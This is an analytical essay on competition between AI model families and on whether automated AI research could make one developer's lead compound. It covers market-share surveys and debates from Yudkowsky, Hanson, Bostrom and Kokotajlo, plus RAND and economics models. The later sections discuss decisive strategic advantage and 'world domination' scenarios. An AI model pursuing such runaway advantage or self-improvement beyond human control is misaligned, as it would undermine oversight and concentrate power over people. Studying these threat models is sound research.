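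Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and published the results in January 2026. Of these companies, 78 percent regularly used OpenAI's models and 44 percent regularly used Anthropic's. OpenAI also received a little over half of the companies' spending on models.

The shares of firms using each family are compatible with Menlo's figures, because a company can use both and spend most of its money on one. The spending estimates do conflict. The investors' interests may be one reason, but differences in what the estimates cover may be another. Menlo's estimate covers models that companies buy through programming interfaces, and a large part of that spending goes to coding, where Claude is especially strong. The very large companies in the other survey may rely more on OpenAI through long-standing contracts with Microsoft.

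The method of averaging could matter just as much. Suppose nine companies each spend $1 million on models, 80 percent of it with OpenAI and the rest with Anthropic. A tenth company spends $20 million, mostly on coding, with 80 percent going to Anthropic and the rest to OpenAI. OpenAI's average share across the ten companies is 74 percent, but its share of total spending is only 39 percent. Surveys that average the percentages executives report will tend to produce something like the first number, and surveys that estimate total spending will produce something like the second.

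Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show its revenue growing much faster than OpenAI's appears to have, which supports Menlo's view of which way shares were moving. The accounts can't be used to determine the shares in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue also includes consumer subscriptions.

Even on Menlo's figures, spending on OpenAI's models grew while the company's share fell. Demirer and colleagues cite Menlo's estimate that spending on programming interfaces rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 34 percent in late 2024 and 25 percent in mid-2025. If those shares applied to that spending, OpenAI's part rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion.

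### Scientists

Scientists seem to use models further behind the frontier than programmers do. In *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (2025), Trišović and colleagues at MIT found that open-weight models dominate in research. The median model built in 2024 was 26 times larger than the median model scientists adopted. These figures include image models as well as text models, so they are weak evidence of GPT's position against Claude or Gemini.

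Old models stay in use longer in science than on commercial platforms because a researcher who has downloaded a model can run it again years later to check a result, even if the developer has stopped supporting it. Researchers who use hosted models behave more like other customers. On OpenRouter in late 2025, the models used for science questions had an average score of 0.47 on the test index, just below the 0.51 average for programming and well below the score of the best available model.

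### DeepSeek's surge

DeepSeek's R1 was a strong test of how quickly users would move to a new family, because it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and anyone could use it for free. Within a week of its release in January 2025, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in the American App Store.

RAND, an American policy institute, examined website traffic from 135 countries. In two months, visits to Chinese chatbots rose by 460 percent, and their share of the total rose from 3 to 13 percent. About half a year later, in August 2025, American services had 93 percent of visits, so Chinese chatbots had at most 7 percent and had lost more than half of their gain.

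DeepSeek has remained a small competitor on the web since then, with 356 million visits in September 2026, a 3.4 percent share. Many people evidently tried it without making it their main assistant. Rivals also removed some of its advantages within weeks. OpenAI, for example, gave free users access to a reasoning model, o3-mini, at the end of January 2025.

Web traffic probably overstates DeepSeek's decline, because other companies can host its open-weight models, and use through those companies isn't counted as visits to DeepSeek's site. DeepSeek's share on OpenRouter peaked in mid-2025, months after the excitement about its app. Software developers who wanted a cheap, capable model had a lasting reason to use DeepSeek, while most consumers could get a good enough assistant free from a company they already knew.

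### Qwen and Llama

Among open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen appears to have displaced Meta's Llama. Llama was the standard choice in 2023 and 2024 for people who wanted to modify a model or run it themselves. In September 2025, Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to a policy brief from Stanford University.

The change was faster among people starting new projects. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, estimated that about half of new modified models on Hugging Face in late 2024 were based on Llama. Less than a year later, Llama's share was about 15 percent and Qwen's was over 40 percent. Existing Llama models stayed available, so Qwen replaced Llama mainly through new choices. Adoption also happens through new choices in Arthur's model, but in this case the established family lost.

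Downloads are a rough measure of use. An automated test can download the same small model thousands of times, and Alibaba offers an unusually large number of models, with more than 50 released on OpenRouter by the middle of 2025. On that platform, which measures use in tokens, Qwen and Llama both had small shares throughout the year, and neither clearly replaced the other.

Meta also contributed to the decline of Llama, the previous leader, which helped Qwen gain users. Many developers found Llama 4 disappointing, and Meta did not release its successor, Muse Spark, with open weights.

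### Where families have been displaced

| Market | Displacement of models | Displacement of families |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers on OpenRouter | Within months | First place changes often, but the main families remain |
| Consumer assistants | Mostly when the developer updates its app | None of the leaders, though ChatGPT has lost share on several counts |
| Large companies | Clear within GPT on Azure | Possible change of leader, with several families in use |
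| Open-weight models for modification | Frequent | Qwen has largely displaced Llama in new projects |

Consumers rarely have to choose a new model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT, so hundreds of millions of people changed models without changing assistants. Programmers who call a model by name have to switch deliberately, and can compare rival families when they do. This may be why first place has changed so often on OpenRouter but has not changed among consumer assistants.

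Developers starting a project with an open-weight model are even freer to choose a different family, because they have no subscription to cancel and no saved conversations to lose. The closest any family has come to replacing another is among these developers, but Qwen did not win nearly all of them, since DeepSeek, Mistral and others continued to attract them.

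## Whether automated AI research would make a lead compound

The leads and market shares seen since 2023 arose while people did most of the work of building AI models. A developer's best model helped its staff write code and run experiments, but rivals usually had one nearly as good. If a family's models did most of the research that produces their successors, a small lead could grow, because the better model would do better research and so produce a still better model. The feedback loop from revenue to compute probably takes at least a year, but a loop through research could repeat as often as a developer finds an improvement.

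This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but definitions vary. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that some would apply to almost any technology. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) more strictly requires that a system help produce a successor that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources, and that such gains continue from one system to the next.

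A family that meets this criterion might still not replace its rivals. If every leading developer has such a loop, they may all speed up together. A lead compounds only if being ahead makes the leader's loop run faster than its rivals' loops and the rivals can't copy the results quickly enough to offset that advantage.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

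Yudkowsky thought automated AI research could make a lead compound. Human researchers have always improved their tools and methods, but their brains stayed the same. An AI system that redesigned itself would also improve its ability to do further research. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, so the reaction doubled in strength about every two minutes. If that factor had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away. He thought AI research might cross a similar threshold, after which a single small project could leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours.

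Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that teams trade, share and copy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, but the team never outpaced the rest of the industry, which adopted its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that the tools did not change the team's brains, so this loop of using tools to improve tools was too weak to test the argument.

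They also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learn. Hanson expected systems that exchange knowledge to beat isolated ones, while Yudkowsky thought that systems with different designs would have trouble using each other's knowledge. Distillation has since worked well between different model families, and frontier models cost more than any small project can afford. Both facts favour Hanson. But Yudkowsky's argument was about a time when AI systems do the research themselves, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

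### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, which a project has if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". Replacement requires much less, because one model family could take nearly all users and compute while governments kept the power to regulate its developer or break it up.

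Bostrom's reasoning about leads also applies to ordinary competition. He compared the usual lag between competitors with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races the lag was typically months or years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If a takeoff lasted only days, the leader would probably finish before its closest rival started, but if it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

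### Leads when progress speeds up gradually

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI takeoff lasted years. An army with technology several decades ahead of its opponent's has usually had a decisive edge. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-year lead would be worth thirty years at the old pace. Kokotajlo guessed that the lead a project needed might shrink to between 0.3 and 3 years. A company could plausibly keep such a lead, because it can hide its own discoveries while using everything that others publish.

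He later corrected part of this argument, because a lead measured in time tends to shrink as progress speeds up. Suppose one car is a kilometre ahead of another. The second car needs six minutes to reach the first car's current position at 10 kilometres an hour, but only 36 seconds at 100. To stay six minutes ahead at that speed, the first car would have to extend its lead to ten kilometres. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration is therefore almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years was in the 20th century.

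How much the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo considered a leader that finds a tenth of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, which its rivals can also use. Suppose the leader starts four units ahead, where one unit is a month of progress at the old speed. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the leader gains ten units a month, nine of them from public research. Its rival gets the same nine and finds half a unit itself. After a year the leader is ten units ahead, but the rival needs only about one month to cover that distance.

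Both ways of measuring the lead are correct, but they support opposite conclusions. For competition between model families, the distance between models probably matters more, because users compare models available at the same time.

### What would happen to a four-month lag

If progress became ten times faster, the four-month lag of the best open-weight models could turn into very different gaps in capability.

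| | Lag in months | Gap, in months of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 4 |
| Ten times faster, and the capability gap stays fixed | 0.4 | 4 |
| Ten times faster, and half of the copying speeds up | 2.2 | 22 |
| Ten times faster, and the copying lag stays fixed | 4 | 40 |

The third row is for a follower that spends two months on research that AI can make ten times faster, and two months on steps that AI can't shorten, such as getting chips and waiting for a long training run. In the last row, the follower is forty months behind by today's standard, which is about the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to July 2026.

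The effect on market share could be just as large. With a growth advantage of 0.1 a month and a mean copying lag of four months, a family grows from a 10 percent share to 14 percent. Suppose that progress ten times as fast makes the advantage ten times as large. The family then reaches 86 percent if the lag stays at four months, but only 14 percent if the lag falls to 0.4 months. This calculation assumes that users respond immediately and in proportion to the gap, which they haven't done so far.

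If the leader and its rivals both have good AI researchers, copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with clues, such as the finished product and the knowledge that the idea works. If only the leader has them, its rivals still copy at human speed, and what they copy may be obsolete by the time they finish. The likely case lies in between, with rivals using AI researchers a few months older than the leader's. Even that gap could matter a lot if AI researchers were improving very quickly.

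Automation could also remove some of the ways improvements spread between model families. A developer that uses AI to do its research needs fewer employees who know its methods, so fewer people can take those methods to a competitor. But anyone who steals the model's parameters gets all of its research ability, rather than only some of its knowledge.

### Trading and hoarding

Critics of Kokotajlo's argument reply that a project that keeps its innovations to itself will grow more slowly than one that sells them, because the seller earns money to buy chips and other companies' innovations. If a project's technology is so good that the project could outgrow everyone without selling its innovations, it could probably do so faster by selling products.

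Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose a hoarder and a seller each start with $50 billion a year. If the seller's budget triples each year while the hoarder keeps getting the same amount from investors, after two years the seller can spend $450 billion a year, nine times as much as the hoarder.

Kokotajlo answered that projects can run for several years on money from investors or a parent company, and that a decisive lead might not take longer than that. Investors do still fund most of AI developers' spending. They might give more to a project that seemed close to a decisive lead, although a project that reveals nothing will struggle to prove its lead.

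A leader also depends on companies that it can't easily replace. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could demand a large share of the gains from working with the leading AI developer, or wait a few months and deal with a rival. Its bargaining position would be much weaker if the leader could keep rivals from catching up for years.

Trade therefore limits how far one developer can outgrow the world economy, but it does much less to protect other AI developers. When a bank buys access to Claude, Anthropic and the bank both gain. OpenAI gets nothing unless the bank also spends more on GPT, so a leader that sells widely could still replace its rivals.

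### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of RAND, puts several of these arguments into equations. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in technology, deployment (how widely each uses AI in production), and accumulated hardware and capital. It assumes AI can do any job a person can do. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the gap widens by itself and nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time.

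Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means a twofold lead. With x for technology, z for deployment, h for hardware, k for other capital and y for income, the equations are

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + λ₃h + μy

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z).

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Wider deployment improves technology at rate β, because developers learn from use, and better technology widens deployment at rate ρ. Higher income pays for more hardware at rate μ. If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, τ limits the deployment gap, and h replaces z in the income equation.

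The most important parameter is λ₁, the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means that the follower catches up through diffusion, and a positive one means that better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh diffusion. If a leader's technology starts out 20 percent better than its rival's and the other feedbacks are ignored, a λ₁ of −0.14 shrinks the lead to about 9.5 percent in five years, while a λ₁ of 0.5 makes the leader's technology about nine times as good as the rival's over the same period.

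When hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps in technology and deployment close only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

The second condition compares how quickly the two gaps fade with how strongly they reinforce each other. A lead can therefore grow even if both would fade separately. When hardware is scarce, the conditions become

λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ.

In one of Sytsma's example settings, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the lead grows because βρ (0.08) exceeds λ₁λ₂ (0.0225). With scarce hardware, the lead shrinks because βμ (0.01) is less than λ₁(λ₃ + μ) (0.015). A shortage of chips limits how far the leader can exploit its better technology, unless the leader reinvests enough to escape the shortage faster than its rival does.

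### What the simulations depend on

Leads shrank in about a fifth of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader's income was only about 30 percent higher on average. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads shrank, which depended instead on the strength of the feedbacks.

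Technology that reinforced its own lead was present in 96 percent of the cases with a hundredfold gap. These cases took a median of about ten years to reach that gap, and the fastest took three, according to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose and aren't probabilities of real outcomes. He drew λ₁ at random between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations had self-reinforcing technology from the start. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have produced far fewer extreme gaps. He chose wide ranges because nobody has measured several of the parameters.

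The upper limit for λ₁ also assumes an answer to the main question. It starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automation makes this four times faster, that half of software progress counts towards technology as the model defines it, and that a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader after diffusion:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

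If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.1. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If both sides had automated equally well, automation would give neither an advantage in this formula.

Another problem is that the calculation estimates how much the logarithmic gap widens each year, but the equation multiplies λ₁ by the existing gap. The two agree only when x is 1, which is when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Above that level, the model makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports. This probably exaggerates the largest gaps, but it doesn't affect the general point that self-reinforcing technology can overwhelm diffusion.

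### From blocs to companies

The feedbacks between technology, deployment and hardware apply to AI developers as well as countries, but with different strengths. Two American companies share staff, suppliers and ideas more easily than two rival blocs do, so technology leads between companies should fade faster. A company in trouble can also raise money from investors or rent chips from a competitor, whereas in the model, a bloc's hardware depends on its own income.

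Reinvestment may be stronger for companies than for countries. Sytsma's values for μ correspond to blocs that spend between 0.3 and 10 percent of their output on AI hardware. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 equaled nearly 60 percent of its revenue. A successful AI developer can therefore spend a much larger share of its income on computing power than a country can, at least until chips run short.

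In the simulations, the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures, such as restrictions on the leader's access to chips, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology but in only 12 percent of those with it. A company has fewer ways to stop a leader than a government does. OpenAI can cut prices, hire Anthropic's researchers or complain to a competition authority, but it can't impose export controls on Anthropic.

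The model also includes only two developers. With three or more, the followers can learn from each other as well as from the leader, and customers who worry about depending on one supplier can support several of them. If one of two companies had a hundred times the other's revenue, it would have 99 percent of their combined revenue and would clearly have replaced its rival. With four rivals that each had a hundredth of its revenue, the leader's share would still be about 96 percent. Extra rivals therefore keep the market divided only if some of them stay fairly close to the leader in revenue.

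### Building on the leader's own model

A developer whose models do its research might help its rivals catch up by selling access to those models. For example, if its seventh model did most of the work on its eighth, and the developer then sold access to the eighth, a rival could use the eighth to research and build a ninth without having paid for the work on either earlier model. The rival would use the leader's model to find improvements, rather than train on its answers as in distillation, and those improvements could make the rival's own model better than the leader's.

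Such a rival would still need chips for experiments and training, and the leader would have started work on its own ninth model earlier. The leader's terms of service can also forbid customers from using its model to develop competing ones. That rule is hard to enforce because improving training code looks much like any other programming.

The leader's best defence is to keep its strongest model for its own researchers. It could sell weaker general models, or specialised ones that are good at law or customer service but not at AI research. It could also limit how much work each customer can buy. If automated researchers use a lot of compute, the leader might prefer to run them on its own projects anyway.

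A developer that withholds its best model when rivals are close will lose customers to whichever rival sells something better. A developer that is a year ahead can keep its best model private and still sell the best product on the market. Withholding therefore does more to preserve a large lead than to create one. It fails if someone steals the model's parameters or a rival reaches the same level with its own models.

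### How strong the research loop is

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, calculated when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or compute. Their condition is

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The threshold of 1 resembles the one in Yudkowsky's reactor. The paper calculates the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given capability requires, by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last term is about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch AI's index. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if one more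 point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive.

The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives about that fourfold increase.

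The paper models a single system, but its equation can also be applied to rivals. Suppose two developers have equal staff and compute and learn nothing from each other, but one has twice the other's algorithmic efficiency. If the total feedback from algorithms to new improvements has an elasticity of 0.8, the leader's efficiency grows 13 percent more slowly than its rival's because it has already made the easiest discoveries, so its lead shrinks even without copying. With an elasticity of 1.2, the leader's efficiency grows 15 percent faster and the lead widens. For two equally equipped developers, the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore also the threshold for a lead that compounds. The lead would be less likely to widen if the rival could copy the leader, and more likely to widen if the leader had more compute.

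It is uncertain whether the 9 percent figure is below the threshold. The fourfold estimate is probably too high. Twofold was the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. If that was the true gain, each point adds only about 4 percent. But the threshold could also be lower. In one of the paper's estimates, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would then fall to about 7 percent.

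The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing as models improve, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Bottlenecks and temporary leads

An acceleration might be brief, because AI could greatly improve one part of model development while another part stays slow. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If two necessary steps use equal compute and AI cuts one step's use by 90 percent, the total falls by 45 percent. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the total would fall only by half.

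A growth spurt would temporarily favour whichever developer started it first. After reaching the limit, the leader would slow down until the other step progressed, while its rivals went through the same spurt. The lead could still last if the leader used that time to win customers or buy scarce chips.

Experiments may be the most important bottleneck, since a new idea is of little use until someone tests it on a model. If AI made ideas plentiful but experiments still required a lot of compute, developers with similar amounts of it would tend to remain close in capability, and those with little would fall behind.

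AI may also improve more quickly at work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, than at work that requires judgement about which problems matter. One developer could then get far ahead in designing algorithms without its assistant becoming much more useful to a lawyer or a teacher. A gap in research ability would affect market share only to the extent that customers noticed the results.

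### What the developers' own figures show

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI already contributes a lot to its research. Besides the fourfold productivity estimate, Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions about how to proceed with AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

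All of these figures come from the company, and none measures how much faster its models improve. Staff can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI slowed down programmers who thought it had sped them up. Lines of code are an even weaker measure, because AI makes it easy to write long programs. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but choosing a good next step is only part of a project. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on problems with a clear score, but they still did badly at complex debugging.

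OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company didn't give the starting point, so the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. The figure also measures OpenAI's use of AI in research and doesn't show how much the research benefits.

Neither company's figures show a widening gap. Both report rapid growth in the use of AI for research, as one would expect if the leading developers were speeding up together. Measuring an advantage would require comparing them, for instance by how much further each advanced with the same staff and compute. The published figures also don't meet the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp*, because they don't show that each new model makes the next improvement easier to find.

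Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in the spring of 2026 is a more direct test, because its own staff could use a model that rivals could not. If Mythos was five points better than any model its rivals had, and each point made research 9 percent more productive, Anthropic's researchers would have been about 54 percent more productive and would have done about two months' extra work in four months. That advantage would have been useful but not overwhelming, and smaller if OpenAI's private models were nearly as good.

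Public rankings after that spring don't show Anthropic pulling away from OpenAI and Google. But a model that began training in the summer may not be on sale yet, so the rankings might not reflect the latest research tools.

If automated AI research makes leads compound, the effect may appear first in the gap between the leading developers and everyone else, since developers with weaker models and fewer chips can automate less research. The time by which open-weight models lag has not clearly grown so far, but if progress accelerated, even a constant lag would mean a widening gap in capability.

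Forecasts mostly concern the speed of progress. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, gave an 8 percent chance. None of these forecasts addresses whether one developer would reach these milestones long before the others.
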